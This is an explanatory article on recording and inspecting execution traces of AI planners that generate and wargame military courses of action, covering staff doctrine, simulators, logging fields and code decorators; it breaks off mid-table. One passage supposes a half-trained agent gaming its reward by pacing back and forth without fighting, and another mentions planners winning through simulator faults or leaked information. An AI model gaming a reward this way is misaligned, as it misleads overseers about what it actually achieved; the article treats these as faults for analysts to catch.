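# Execution traces for inspecting AI-generated military courses of action

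## Courses of action, simulated runs and execution traces

A course of action (COA) is one candidate plan for a military mission. It states who does what, where, when and for what purpose. Staff officers have long written COAs by hand and debated them over a map. Software called a planner can now also write COAs and play each one out against an opponent in a simulated wargame. A run is one complete play of the scenario, and an execution trace is the time-ordered record of a run. The trace records what the planner observed, what it decided, what its units did and what followed. The analyst who reads the trace is usually a planning officer or other subject-matter expert and seldom a programmer.

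### How a staff develops and compares plans

The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) sets out a decision process of seven steps: receipt of mission, mission analysis, COA development, COA analysis, COA comparison, COA approval and the production of orders. (The guide draws on a field manual whose planning chapters the Army replaced two years later with *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), so a serving staff may find details changed.)

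The staff first develops COAs in the third step, drawing a sketch of the movements and writing a statement for each one. It then rejects any COA that fails one of five tests. A COA must be feasible with the available resources, acceptable in losses and risk, suitable (it solves the problem legally and ethically), distinguishable from the other options, and complete from start to finish. According to *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016), a commander typically wants at least three COAs.

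In the fourth step, analysis, the staff tests each plan against an enemy. A few leaders may talk it through, or the staff may run a computer simulation, but the best-known technique is the war game, which proceeds in turns of action, reaction and counteraction. The attacking side briefs its planned action, and the intelligence officer, playing the enemy, responds. The attacker then adjusts, and the leader of the session decides what happened, often using a calculator that estimates casualties from the two sides' combat power. The guide allows 30 to 45 minutes for laying out the starting positions, the same for the first turn and half an hour for each later turn, so a three-hour session covers only four or five turns of a single plan.

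A 1993 review of hundreds of studies and reports, which the National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998) drew on, found that in practice staffs frequently skipped the war game or played it superficially, and that they tracked their alternatives with "no audit trails". When staffs did produce three options, people sometimes called them the best, the look-alike and the throw-away. This evidence is old and concerns human staffs working on paper, but an execution trace can supply the missing audit trail.

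Staffs that record a war game commonly use a synchronization matrix, which Kott and colleagues describe as a type of Gantt chart, with time across the top and functions down the side. In the Army guide's example for a brigade, the columns cover the starting positions and then six-hour turns, each split into action, reaction and counteraction. The rows begin with weather, the enemy and the decision points, followed by the brigade's own units, grouped under maneuver, intelligence, fires, protection, sustainment and command. An officer can read down a column to see everything that happens at one time, or along a row to follow one unit through the battle. Officers who have worked with such a matrix will find a run laid out on a timeline largely familiar. Kott and colleagues relied on this familiarity when they built CADET, a planner that expands a commander's outline into as many as 500 detailed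 actions and displays them as a synchronization matrix or as animated movement on a map.

### How a simulator plays a plan

A combat simulator models the ground, the units and their weapons, and advances the battle in small steps. At each step, the two sides commit to actions, and the simulator calculates who moved, who saw whom and who hit what. These results usually depend partly on chance, so the same plan can end differently in two runs. The US services own several such simulators, including AFSIM, OneSAF and JSAF. *Game Theory and Prescriptive Analytics for Naval Wargaming Battle Management Aids* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2022) surveys them for use in automated wargaming.

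*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype, still in development at the US Military Academy, in which two squads of about ten soldiers each fight over a mock village at an Army training center. The prototype's state is the whole situation at one moment, including the positions of everyone on both sides. The observation is the part of the state that the planner receives, which here is only the soldier's own coordinates and the expected coordinates of the objective. An action is either one small step in some direction or a shot.

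The reward is a number that scores what happened. In Corbett's scheme for an attack mission, destroying the enemy squad adds 5 points and losing the friendly squad subtracts 5. Each enemy death adds 0.45 and each friendly death subtracts 0.50. A move toward the enemy adds 0.002, and a move away subtracts 0.0008. The run stops after 5,000 steps if neither squad has destroyed the other. The agent is penalized for each friendly death but receives no count of who is still alive. An analyst should know this before calling an agent reckless for pressing on with half its squad gone.

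A policy is the rule the planner uses to pick an action in each situation. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards over a run, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is less than one, so later rewards count for less.

The same simulator can also play back a plan that a person wrote. In Corbett's first trials, which involved no machine learning, a simulated squad walked a route that a leader had drawn in the Army's ordinary planning software for tablets.

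Planners come in three main kinds. Planners built on rules and search, such as CADET, use stored knowledge of how units fight to work out tasks, timings and enemy reactions. Reinforcement-learning planners learn a policy over many runs by reinforcing whatever earned reward. *AI Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro Symbolic Methods* (2024), by Harradon and colleagues at Charles River Analytics, describes a variety called neural program policies, in which human-written code fixes the structure of the decisions. Language-model planners draft COAs from a description of the mission, and *COA-GPT* (2024) is an early example.

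### Plan, policy and trace

A plan sets out intended actions, with branches for different contingencies. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation, and a trace records what happened in one run. People often confuse the three, partly because they can all look the same on a map, as arrows moving toward an objective.

The Army guide gives an example of a plan with three branches. It is a "decision support matrix", in which a staff writes down in advance what the commander will do if certain things happen. Suppose a planner runs this plan in the simulator, the enemy leaves only a platoon on the hill called Objective Dallas, and no enemy crosses the line on the map called Phase Line Black.

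| Decision | If | Then | What the trace of this run holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit the reserve | The enemy crosses Phase Line Black and 1st Battalion is at 60% of its combat power | The reserve moves into 1st Battalion's area | Nothing |
| Go over to the defense | More than a reinforced company of enemy is on Objective Dallas | Both battalions take up a hasty defense until attack aviation has set the conditions for an attack | Nothing |
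| Start the attack | Less than a company is on Objective Dallas, and the cavalry, both battalions and the artillery are in place | Both battalions attack | The sighting, the order, the attack and its result |

The trace may be excellent evidence about the attack, but it does not show whether the reserve would have arrived in time or the hasty defense would have held. Ten more runs against a weak enemy would not show this either.

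The table also shows how a plan differs from a policy. It has no row for an enemy company at exactly full strength on Dallas, which is too strong for the third row and too weak for the second. A human staff can accept that gap because a commander will be there to decide. A policy returns an action in every situation, including those nobody thought about while building it. That action may still be a bad one, and if the policy is a neural network, there is no written table in which to look it up.

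John Schmitt, a Marine Corps officer, used a tree diagram to show how a branching plan relates to actual events. In the main diagram of his *Out of Sync with Maneuver Warfare*, gray lines show every development the staff has foreseen, and a single black line shows what happened. The black line passes through decision point C, which has branches C1, C2 and C3, and continues to the next decision point, which has three more. Based on the diagram's labels, the bottom row has eighteen endpoints, and the black line reaches one of them.

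Schmitt meant the tree as a criticism of the synchronization matrix. He called the matrix a "contingency script" that breaks down as soon as events fall outside the tree, as when the staff expects tanks on one of two approaches and the enemy infiltrates with light infantry instead. He was answering Kenneth McKenzie, who had argued in *Fighting in the Real World* that synchronization is a method for "shaping, not scripting" a battle. The later sources are closer to McKenzie on the matrix's purpose. Kott and colleagues write that the analysis is meant to test whether a COA is feasible and to find the range of probable actions, and Marine Corps University warns its students not to over-script subordinate units.

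But Schmitt's objection applies more strongly to traces than to the matrix. A trace gives an exact time and place for everything, so it looks even more like a script, and it can contain only events that the simulator can produce. Corbett notes that the prototype cannot yet represent a squad sending scouts ahead or using drones or indirect fire, so its traces cannot show a plan failing under mortar fire.

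### Judging the plan and judging the planner

Analysts inspect a run for two purposes, the first of which is to judge whether the plan is good. The trace serves this purpose much as a scribe's notes do in a human war game. OpAnalytics' *Records and Chronology*, background material for wargaming courses from the US Naval Postgraduate School, calls a complete and accurate chronology critical for any game that will be used for analysis. Such a record can provide direct evidence for several of the Army's five tests. Fuel that runs out on the second day bears on feasibility, and the casualty count bears on whether the losses are acceptable. The record is of little help with other tests, because a single trace cannot show that a plan differs from its rivals, and a simulator that scores only kills and ground has no information about legality.

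The other purpose is to judge whether the planner chose its actions for sound reasons that would also apply in the next scenario. XAITK's *After Action Review for AI (AARfAI)*, a tool for this purpose, helps domain experts find bugs in a reinforcement-learning agent that plays a custom StarCraft II game. Experts can either trace a loss to the bad decision that caused it or search summaries of a whole game for faults in the agent's predictions.

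The two judgments can differ, since a poor decision can win because an enemy shot happened to miss, and a sound one can lose. The reward can also be misleading. Corbett's prototype gives 0.002 points for a move toward the enemy and subtracts 0.0008 for a move away. If each of the 5,000 steps carries one decision, a soldier who only paces forward and back gains 5 points, loses 2, and ends the run 3 points ahead without firing a shot. Corbett does not report any agent doing this, and a well-trained policy should avoid it, because destroying the enemy squad earns about three times as much. A half-trained policy might still produce it, because a lost fight loses 5 points or more. In a list of scores, that run would look like a modest success, but a planning officer watching a map replay would spot the pacing in seconds.

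### Why a planner may play Red

In wargames, Blue is one's own side and Red is the enemy. Many planners write Blue's plan, but a planner can also play Red and attack a Blue plan that people wrote, which is often better for finding weaknesses.

In the staff's own war game, the intelligence officer plays Red, works for the same commander as the planners, and has half an hour per turn. The Army guide advises the staff not to get frustrated with this officer "for effectively role playing the threat", and recommends bringing in red team members, who are trained to give an independent and critical view. Software is not subject to these pressures, and it can play against the same Blue plan thousands of times and keep the Red actions that damage it most. Johnson and colleagues list an automated "red team cognitive agent" among the applications of automated wargaming.

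*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, 2026) reports that Blue's win rate across 50 scenarios fell from 0.920 to 0.820 when Red could draw eight candidate replies and play the best of them. If each scenario counts once, Blue's wins fell from 46 to 41, so five of them had depended on Red not looking for a better reply. The result illustrates that testing against a passive opponent can overstate how well Blue would do against one that adapts. A drop is expected, since a Red that picks the reply that scores best against Blue should do better than one that does not pick. The scenarios and the scoring are synthetic, so the size of the drop means little for real operations.

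Putting the planner on Red's side also makes the traces easier to read. The Blue plan stays fixed and the analyst already knows it, so only Red's choices and the simulation's random outcomes change from run to run. When Red wins, the analyst can look for the point where Blue's plan failed, such as a reserve moving too late, and report it to the people who wrote the plan.

A simulated Red win points to a possible weakness in Blue's plan, but it doesn't predict what a real enemy will do. Charles River Analytics does claim prediction for one of its products. Its page on *Probabilistic COA Reasoner Enhanced by Meta Reinforcement Learning (PERCIVAL-MERLIN)* describes a system "accurately predicting adversary COAs". A planner can find a way to defeat Blue with only a simulator and a reward, but predicting the enemy also requires knowledge of how that enemy thinks, what it values and what it has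 trained to do. A planner that learned only by winning runs has none of this knowledge. Red can also win because of a fault in the simulator, such as one that lets tanks cross a river no tank could ford. Blue's plan then needs no repair, but the final score looks the same as it would for a real weakness, so an analyst has to examine the run itself to tell which it was.

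## What the record must hold to answer an analyst's questions

Someone decides before a run what to store, and an analyst can examine only that. The smallest record a planner can leave is the finished plan, and one experiment shows what experienced officers can tell from the plan alone.

### What judges could tell from a finished plan

Kott and colleagues took five brigade-sized attacks from past Army exercises, each with a synchronization matrix that a human staff had drawn up. They used CADET to produce another matrix for each attack from the same sketch and statement. A retired officer then reviewed CADET's matrices as an ordinary user would, and changed or deleted at most 2 to 3% of the entries.

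The experimenters prepared every plan in two styles to keep prejudice about computers out of the grades. They made a copy of each human plan with standard abbreviations and correct spelling, so that it looked machine-made, and a copy of each CADET plan with typical human misspellings and inconsistencies. Nine judges, mostly serving Army and Marine officers, each graded four of the resulting 20 packages. No judge saw the same scenario twice or was told who or what had made the plans.

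The human plans averaged 4.4 on a ten-point scale and CADET's averaged 4.2, with a standard deviation of about 2. The instructions defined a grade of 5 as the typical quality of current practice, so both averages were slightly below it. A CADET plan took about 0.4 person-hours to produce, compared with an estimated 16 for a staff.

The time saving is clear, but the evidence for equal quality is weak. Nine judges each graded four packages, and the 36 grades were so scattered that a real gap of a full point could easily go unnoticed. Presentation may also have affected the grades more than authorship did. The human plans averaged 3.9 in their original form and 4.4 with the tidied copies included, so the tidied copies must have averaged about 5. Neater presentation apparently raised the grade for the same content by about a full point, although some of that may be chance. Some judges strongly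 disliked the detail in CADET's matrices, apparently because they assumed staff officers had wasted hours writing it.

CADET's users also had trouble reading its matrices, although the layout was conventional. Kott and colleagues suspect that a synchronization matrix works well as shorthand for one's own thinking but poorly as a way to understand someone else's. An officer who sat through the planning can remember the reasons the matrix omits, but nobody can do so when a machine did the planning.

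One of CADET's own rules shows what goes missing. When a unit has to pass through friendly lines and enemy artillery is within range, CADET assumes that the enemy will shell the unit, and it assigns a friendly battery to fire back. A judge who sees only the battery's task can check its timing and range, but cannot tell which threat put it there. To find that out, an analyst needs a record that answers several questions:

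- What happened?
- What did the planner know?
- What was it trying to do?
- Why did it take this action?
- Why did it not take another?
- What did it expect?
- Can someone repeat the run?

### How military simulations learned what to log

Builders of military simulations have worked on these questions since at least 1994, when W. L. Johnson presented Debrief, a system that explained the behavior of simulated fighter pilots. The pilots were built on Soar, a rule-based architecture for AI agents. According to *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004), Debrief saved the pilot's state throughout a mission. Afterward it restored a saved state, changed parts of it and checked whether the pilot would still make the same decision. It then explained the decision by citing the details that altered it when changed.

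Debrief could therefore answer "why" questions and some hypothetical ones. But it depended on Soar's learning mechanism, so it could not be used directly with other kinds of planner. Taylor, Knudsen and Holt, in *Explaining Agent Behavior*, add that it hindered the performance of the agent it explained.

Van Lent and colleagues kept the idea of a stored log, but not the experiments, in Full Spectrum Command, an Army training game in which a captain leads about 120 simulated soldiers through fighting in a town. The game wrote a time-stamped record whenever a soldier fired, a unit formed or changed, or a task began or changed status. The record of a shot included the weapon, range, shooter, target, chance of a hit and result. The record of a task included its parent task, so a reader could trace a squad's task of securing a perimeter up to the platoon's order to clear the building.

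A mission lasted from 30 minutes to two hours and produced thousands or tens of thousands of these records. Software then picked out nine kinds of key event to mark on a timeline: deaths and wounds among friendly troops, enemy troops and civilians; a unit's first contact with the enemy; and the start and end of platoon tasks.

During the replay, the player could click on a friendly soldier and choose from a fixed menu of questions about the platoon's mission, progress, organization, numbers and ammunition. The menu had no questions about why the platoon acted as it did. The game's task data specified that a platoon secures the perimeter before it assaults the building, but nobody had recorded the reason, so the system could not give one.

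Early versions also answered questions about squads and fire teams. Van Lent and colleagues removed those answers, partly to keep the captain's attention on platoons and partly because the answers exposed behavior that did not match Army doctrine. That may be reasonable in a training game, but someone inspecting a planner needs the answers that expose such behavior.

TRACE, which Young and Harper presented in 2005, gave users more of the agent's internal data. Taylor and colleagues report that users could look through the agent's beliefs, goals and percepts (the data from its senses) and use a graph of causes to see why it had made a decision. They cite TRACE and the Full Spectrum Command system as examples of reliance on behavior traces, which they consider essential but insufficient because the traces leave out, for example, why the agent selected a particular goal.

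*Design Recommendations to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring*, by Gomboc, Solomon and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of what goes wrong. They connected a new explanation system to Full Spectrum Command and to an early release of the Army simulator OneSAF, and repeatedly found that fields were missing.

Full Spectrum Command logged events but not positions at regular intervals, so the explanation system usually could not give a soldier's location unless he was firing or starting a task at that moment. The game modeled whether a soldier was standing, kneeling or prone, but the team had not logged it, so the system could not answer two questions about posture. OneSAF assigned who would throw the grenade and who would enter the room first during the run, but the release the team used did not save these assignments. The team had to watch a run and type them in.

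They also entered the mission phases by hand and matched them to the written plan. This gave wrong answers whenever a unit deviated from the plan, for example because the enemy forced it to withdraw. A record therefore has to store the task a unit is actually carrying out, even when the plan already assigns it one.

The explanation system could not answer any "why" question in either simulator. When OneSAF's soldiers cleared a room, it could describe the steps but not answer "Why did you throw a grenade into the room?" The grenade was meant to suppress enemy fire, but the simulator recorded the throw but not its purpose. Some actions were not part of a plan. For example, a OneSAF soldier fired automatically if he perceived an enemy, had ammunition and was allowed to shoot. Gomboc and colleagues recommend labeling behavior as ordered, planned or reactive. The log should also record the subgoal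 behind each planned action and the conditions that triggered each reactive one.

In 2006 Taylor and colleagues tried to fill this gap with knowledge from outside the trace. They extended VISTA, a 2002 toolkit for displaying what simulated agents are doing. The extended version combined a simulated pilot's behavior trace with written descriptions of air combat, of how the designers had organized the pilot's goals and of what was on the screen. Users could find out why the pilot was pursuing a goal, which other goals it might have pursued and why it was not pursuing them. A separate program assembled these explanations by observing the pilot from outside, so the pilot's own software did not have to produce them and the method could be used with other planners. But this also meant that VISTA reconstructed the reasons without direct access to the pilot's decisions.

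Taylor and colleagues tested the display on six software testers and six engineers who build such agents. Half of each group used the full version, and the rest used one without goals or explanations. All the participants watched three interceptions: one correct, one in which the pilot chose the wrong missile, and one in which it began too early. Those with the full version described the pilot's hidden decisions better, gave more accurate times and distances, and detected errors more consistently. Some errors were almost impossible to see from the pilot's actions alone, as when it did the right thing for the wrong reason. The result supports logging goals as well as movements, but the groups were tiny and the published summary gives no scores. No subject-matter experts, who would have been most like a planning officer, were available.

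### Options, values and predicted futures

These explanation systems served agents that followed hand-written rules. A planner that searches or learns also gives a weight to each action it considers. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a study for the British defense ministry, proposes logging every action the planner considered at each step, along with its weight.

In Monte Carlo tree search, one of the recommended methods, the planner simulates many continuations from the current situation before it acts. For each action a in situation s, it records the visit count N(s, a), which is the number of times it has tried that action, and the average score Q(s, a) = W(s, a) / N(s, a), where W(s, a) is the total score of those trials. The search often returns to actions that have scored well, but it also tries some that it has rarely tested.

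In this invented example, a Red planner runs 1,000 trials before crossing a river, scoring each win as 1 and each loss as 0.

| Option | Visits | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Cross at the ford | 520 | 0.61 |
| Cross at the bridge | 455 | 0.60 |
| Wait for dark | 25 | 0.35 |

A log of actions alone would hold one entry, the crossing at the ford. The fuller log shows that the ford and the bridge were nearly tied, and that the planner rejected waiting after only 25 trials, which is weak evidence. If the planner also stores the futures it simulated, the analyst might see that the ford led to a quick fight on the far bank and the bridge to a long siege. Goodman and colleagues regard decisions like this as critical because the options had very similar values but led to very different results.

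What a planner can log depends on how it works. A trained policy that acts without searching can log a value or probability for each action, but no simulated futures, because it does not run the simulator when it chooses. CADET does not compare alternatives. It works out an action, the enemy's reaction and a counteraction, then stops. To answer "why not another?", it could log only the conditions that led its rules to one set of tasks rather than another. Its output contains much more information about expected outcomes, including predicted enemy reactions and each unit's projected losses, fuel and ammunition over time. When a plan breaks a constraint, CADET still finishes the plan and highlights the problem for the user.

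Goodman and colleagues suggest enforcing doctrine by removing forbidden actions from the list before the planner chooses. A forbidden action then has no visits and no value, and an analyst could easily conclude that the planner had evaluated and rejected it. The record should therefore list the removed actions and name the rule that excluded each one. Some planners choose among ready-made scripts, such as "take cover" or "seek high ground", and leave the detailed moves to the script. Their records should name the chosen script, since the moves alone would suggest many small decisions that the planner never made.

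Values and visit counts show what the planner preferred, but as Goodman and colleagues acknowledge, they are not direct evidence of why. Establishing the reason takes separate tests.

### What was true and what the side could see

In most wargames, each side sees its own units and only those enemy units within sight and range. Analysts watching a replay usually see everything. Unless the record separates what each side could see from the full picture, they may blame the planner for sending units into an ambush it could not have detected.

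The record should hold the observation exactly as the planner received it at each decision. Goodman and colleagues propose an "observation filter" for this purpose, a simulator function that returns only what a given unit or group can see. They point out that real commanders depend on reports from their units, which cannot pass on everything they see, whereas computer wargames usually show a commander everything at once. If a simulator models these reports, the record should store the time of a sighting and the time its report arrived in separate fields.

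Storing both the true state and the planner's observation also lets an analyst check whether the planner received information it shouldn't have. If Red's planner observes a Blue tank that no Red unit could have seen or reported, information has leaked from the true state, and a Red win in that run is weak evidence against Blue's plan.

Some planners also estimate where hidden enemy units might be. That estimate needs a field of its own, since it can be wrong even when every sighting was accurate.

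### Repeating a run

A replay shows stored data, while a re-run simulates the battle again. Only a re-run can test what would have happened if one decision had been different, but it requires much more information about the starting conditions.

Simulators usually take their chance events from a generator that turns a starting number, called a seed, into a sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed gives the same sequence, but to reproduce the same chance events, the software must also use the numbers in the same order. Suppose the 40th number decides whether a Blue tank hits its target. In the re-run, Red takes a different road and two extra shots are fired early on, so the tank gets the 42nd number instead. It may now miss because of the different number, even if the change of road had no effect on the shot itself.

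One remedy is to give each unit or type of event its own sequence of random numbers. Another is to record the chance events themselves. OpenSpiel, DeepMind's collection of games and game-playing programs, treats chance as an additional player and records its moves in the history with everyone else's. As Goodman and colleagues explain, the starting position and the list of moves then determine the state of the game exactly. An analyst can change one of Red's decisions and keep the same chance outcomes wherever the same events still occur.

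A re-run with the same seed can still differ from the original if the timing changes. The military simulator JSAF behaved differently from one run to the next, in part because of "subtle timing issues", and this was one reason Taylor and colleagues used a recorded log in their study. A planner that searches for a fixed number of seconds will also complete more trials on a faster computer. Its record should include the number of trials completed at each decision, as well as the run's important states in case a re-run does not match.

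The record must also identify the exact simulator release, scenario file, planner code and network weights, along with the settings for each. A label such as "the Red planner" is too vague, because simulators change between releases and a trained planner can change with them. One OneSAF release failed to save the grenade-thrower assignments, but Gomboc and colleagues note that newer releases do save them. While OpenAI was training its agent for the game Dota 2, the game's code and settings changed, and OpenAI developed a technique it called "surgery" to resume training without starting over.

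The table sets out the fields for all seven questions. The last column holds data that exist only inside the planner.

| Question | True simulator state | What the side could see | What the planner adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Position, strength and supplies of every unit at regular intervals; each shot and its result | Sightings and reports, with the time each arrived | The orders it gave |
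| What did it know? | Actual enemy positions, for comparison | The exact observation at each decision | Its estimate of hidden enemy units |
| What was it trying to do? | Whether the goal was in fact met | Whether the goal appeared to be met | Current task, parent task and goal; the reward scheme; conditions for giving up |
| Why this action? | Whether the conditions behind the action really held | The sightings that set it off | Whether it was ordered, planned or reactive; the rule or routine that ran, with its inputs |
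| Why not another? | Whether the alternative was physically possible | Whether it looked possible | Each option's value and visit count; forbidden options and the rule that excluded them |
| What did it expect? | What followed, for comparison | How much of that the side saw | Predicted enemy replies, losses, timings and final score |
| Can someone repeat the run? | Starting state, seeds, chance events, simulator release and scenario file | Settings of the observation filter | Code version, network weights, seed, settings and number of trials |

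Few planners will fill every cell. An empty cell is still useful if the record includes the reason, such as that the planner does not predict futures. Many of the planner's fields have to come from inside its code. Decorators can capture them by recording each call to a marked function.

### In which phase an advantage arose

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) is a South Korean design proposal for software that would cover the whole planning process. When the system recommends a COA, Park, Shim and Kim want it to justify each predicted outcome, show in which phases the advantages or disadvantages arose, and identify what may need adjusting. This is close to what a commander would ask for, but a log of values and visit counts does not provide it directly.

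The record can show how much each phase contributed to the outcome by storing an estimate of the chance of success at the start and after every phase. If V₀ is the estimate at the start and Vₖ is the estimate after phase k, then phase k contributed Vₖ − Vₖ₋₁. For example, suppose the estimate for an attack starts at 0.50, falls to 0.45 after a river crossing and rises to 0.80 after the fight for a hill, and the attack then succeeds, which counts as 1. The crossing lowered the estimate by 0.05, the fight for the hill raised it by 0.35 and the final phase raised it by 0.20. These changes add up to the full rise from 0.50 to 1.

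Most of the gain on the hill could still have been luck. The planner can separate luck from the effect of an order if it also stores an estimate after each order but before the simulator draws the chance events. For example, the order to attack from the flank might have raised the estimate from 0.45 to 0.55, and a lucky hit on Blue's command vehicle might then have raised it to 0.80. Goodman and colleagues give a similar example, in which a lucky missile sinks Blue's only aircraft carrier early in the game. An analyst would want to know that this can happen, and perhaps that it happens in 2 to 5% of games, but shouldn't credit Red's plan for it.

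These figures are only as accurate as the estimates behind them. If the planner undervalues an early move, such as placing a reserve near the hill, the benefit will show up only in the later phase when the reserve attacks. The record should also show whether the estimates use the true state or only what the side could see, because the choice affects the results. Analysts can use a phase-by-phase account to decide where to look first, but they still have to work out which decision produced the gain.

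### Volume, secrecy and private codes

A complete record can be very large. OpenAI's Dota 2 agent received about 16,000 input values at each step, and Goodman and colleagues estimate that a player makes at least 100,000 decisions in a game. Storing every input would take about 1.6 billion numbers per game. Recording the agent's search would add more data. MuZero, a DeepMind planner, ran 800 simulations for each move in board games. If each simulation added one position, the record would have to hold hundreds of positions for every decision.

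The record can omit most of this. For each decision, the planner can store the options it compared directly, their values and counts, and the one future it considered most likely. If re-running the planner reproduces its results exactly, analysts can recreate the rest when they need it. Gomboc and colleagues suggest calculating the outcomes of alternatives only when the processor has spare capacity, and Goodman and colleagues recommend letting users adjust the logging.

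Someone may switch off a field before anyone knows it will matter. Full Spectrum Command's code contained a great deal of debugging output, nearly all of it disabled, and Gomboc and colleagues found that much of it would have been valuable.

Park and colleagues note that security restrictions keep details of military planning systems from the public, which makes it hard to judge how mature the systems are. A full trace may be more sensitive than the plan itself, because hit probabilities reveal how well a weapon performs, sightings reveal a sensor's range, and rejected options reveal what else the force might do. An analyst without the right clearance may receive a trace with the sensor data removed and be unable to check what the planner knew. An organization that kept the true state and the observations in separate files could release one without the other. It should label any field it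 withholds, because a blank could otherwise suggest that the planner had seen nothing.

Finally, some fields make sense only to the people who programmed them. In one sample from Full Spectrum Command's log, the software creates a task and updates it four times within 0.002 seconds. The updates only filled in the task's details, but a reader could conclude that the soldier kept changing his mind. The game's internal units often did not match real Army squads and platoons. The game also gave locations as bare coordinates, whereas the OneSAF version could give a soldier's distance and direction from the target.

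The record must define even ordinary words. In Full Spectrum Command, a "green" ammunition status meant that a platoon had used less than 75% of its ammunition, so a platoon with only 30% left was still green. Gomboc and colleagues eventually wrote separate logging code with labels that explained the data. They recommend grouping the small entries that make up one action, and warn that adding such features to a finished simulator requires extensive changes.

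## Marking the planner's code so that it records its own decisions

A decorator can record a decision only if the planner's code makes that decision in a distinct step. Many reinforcement-learning planners have no such steps because a single neural network takes in the observation and outputs orders for every unit. Marking its one function would only duplicate what the simulator already stores. *AI Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro Symbolic Methods*, by Harradon and colleagues, describes neural program policies, which break the planner into named steps that a developer can mark.

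### A program with gaps for a neural network

In a neural program policy, people write an ordinary program, the policy program, that lays out how a force fights. It might scout first, then choose where to attack, then move and assault. Where the right choice depends on the situation in ways the programmers cannot spell out, they leave a gap for a neural network to fill. Four instructions connect the program to the network:

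- OBSERVE passes the network the information for its next choice.
- ACT offers the network a set of options and returns the one it picks.
- REWARD gives the network a score.
- DONE marks the end of the run.

The program runs normally until it reaches an ACT, where it waits for the network's choice. It then resumes and turns that choice into detailed orders for the simulator, so one choice can produce a great many orders. Training uses the scores to adjust the network and does not change the human-written code.

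Leaving gaps in a program is a much older idea. In 1997, Parr and Russell proposed hand-written machines with "choice states", where the best action was still to be learned. A programmer could constrain such a machine as little or as much as desired, up to a complete solution. *Adaptation-Based Programming in Haskell* (2011) traces how this work led to ALisp, an extension of the programming language Lisp in which "choice points" serve much the same purpose as ACT. In *Concurrent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Marthi and colleagues then extended ALisp to agents that control several things at once, as a commander does, and tested it on a complex computer game.

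Research on ALisp mainly concerned how to learn at the choice points, and when learning would find the best policy given unlimited runs. But even unlimited runs can find only the best policy that the program allows. This seriously limits a planner that plays Red to find weaknesses. If the program offers only ground attacks, training will never discover a helicopter raid, and the trace will not show that the option was missing.

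In return, the network has far less to learn. Harradon and colleagues applied neural program policies to standard control problems and to the strategy game StarCraft II, which they extended with naval, undersea and support functions. Charles River Analytics also credits a "neuro-symbolic" mix of learning and human knowledge with cutting training time a thousandfold in a planning project for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, according to the company's own announcement of a $9.9 million follow-on contract.

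People can also read the policy program. Charles River Analytics presents its PERCIVAL-MERLIN project as a way for commanders and analysts to write friendly and enemy COAs in a form that both people and computers can use. However, the program shows only which choices the network will have to make, so an analyst needs a trace to see what the network chose.

### An attack on a command post

In this invented example, Red has a company of ten tanks and must capture a Blue command post. The road to the front of the post is 3 km long, and two Blue tanks guard it. A farm track leads 7 km around to the rear, where Red's scouts have seen nobody. Red can also delay for 30 minutes while the scouts look again. REWARD gives Red 1 point for taking the post and nothing otherwise. DONE ends the run when Red takes the post, loses all its tanks or reaches the six-hour limit.

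The part of the policy program that handles the attack might look like this, in simplified code that is also invented:

```python
@trace
def attack_command_post(self):
    axis = self.choose_axis(self.reports)
    if axis == "delay":
        return self.hold(minutes=30)
    return self.move_and_assault(axis)

@trace(also=["probabilities"])
def choose_axis(self, reports):
    OBSERVE(reports)
    axis, self.probabilities = ACT(["front", "rear", "delay"])
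    return axis
```

Each "def" line begins a function, a named piece of the program that other parts can call. People wrote all of this code, including the three options. The network only picks one of the options when the program reaches ACT. The functions `hold()` and `move_and_assault()` are defined elsewhere in the program and carry the same "@trace" mark. After a delay, the program calls `attack_command_post()` again.

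In Harradon and colleagues' system, every trace already holds all the observations and both sides' actions. The "@trace" decorator adds each marked function's arguments (its inputs), its return value (its result) and any other data the developer names. In the example, the developer has named the probabilities.

When the program calls a marked function, the decorator opens an entry with the function's name and arguments, and then lets the function run. If that function calls another marked function, the new entry goes inside the one that is still open. When the function finishes, the decorator adds the return value and closes the entry. One attack might leave this nested record:

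```text
06:10  attack_command_post()
           06:10  choose_axis(reports = {front: "2 tanks", rear: "none seen"})
                      probabilities: front 0.41, rear 0.46, delay 0.13
                      returned: "rear"
           06:10  move_and_assault(axis = "rear")
                      returned: "post taken" at 06:52
       returned: "post taken"
```

The full trace would also contain thousands of small movements and shots between 06:10 and 06:52. Nesting links Red's movements to `move_and_assault()` and links that function to the attack it belonged to, much as the parent-task entries did in Full Spectrum Command.

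Without such labels, the task must be inferred from the movements. Charles River Analytics took that approach in its DISCERN project, under a $140,000 contract from the US Navy. The company says it used neural program policies to train StarCraft II agents with a built-in hierarchy, and added a model that identified the agents' higher-level objectives and gave a confidence for each. A decorated trace doesn't need this estimate for any objective that has its own marked function.

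If the developer had left out `also=["probabilities"]`, the record would contain only the word "rear" and would hide a near-tie, like the actions-only log of the river crossing. Red's planner draws its choice at random according to the probabilities, so two runs that reach this point will pick different axes about 60% of the time (1 − (0.41² + 0.46² + 0.13²)). A planner set to take the most probable option would attack from the rear every time. The record should include this setting, because the probabilities alone don't show whether Red's choice can vary between runs.

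The 0.46 is how often the policy picks the rear in this situation, not Red's chance of winning. A badly trained policy can give a high probability to an attack that usually fails. To see what outcome the planner predicted, the developer would have to record another field, such as the planner's estimate of the final score for each option, if it computes one.

### Turning many calls into answers

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, also put decorators on functions to log the state of a robot's program before and after each call. But their system combines the logs from many calls into a model of which actions the robot takes in which situations. People can then ask the robot when it takes an action, what it does when a condition holds, and why it didn't do something.

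To answer a "when" question, the system sorts the situations in its model into those where the robot takes the action and those where it does not. It then looks for a short logical rule that separates the two groups, and turns the rule into a sentence with a template. If Red's planner had such a model, its log of attacks from the rear might reduce to this table:

| Have scouts reported? | Have they seen a guard at the rear? | Is it dark? | Does Red attack from the rear? |
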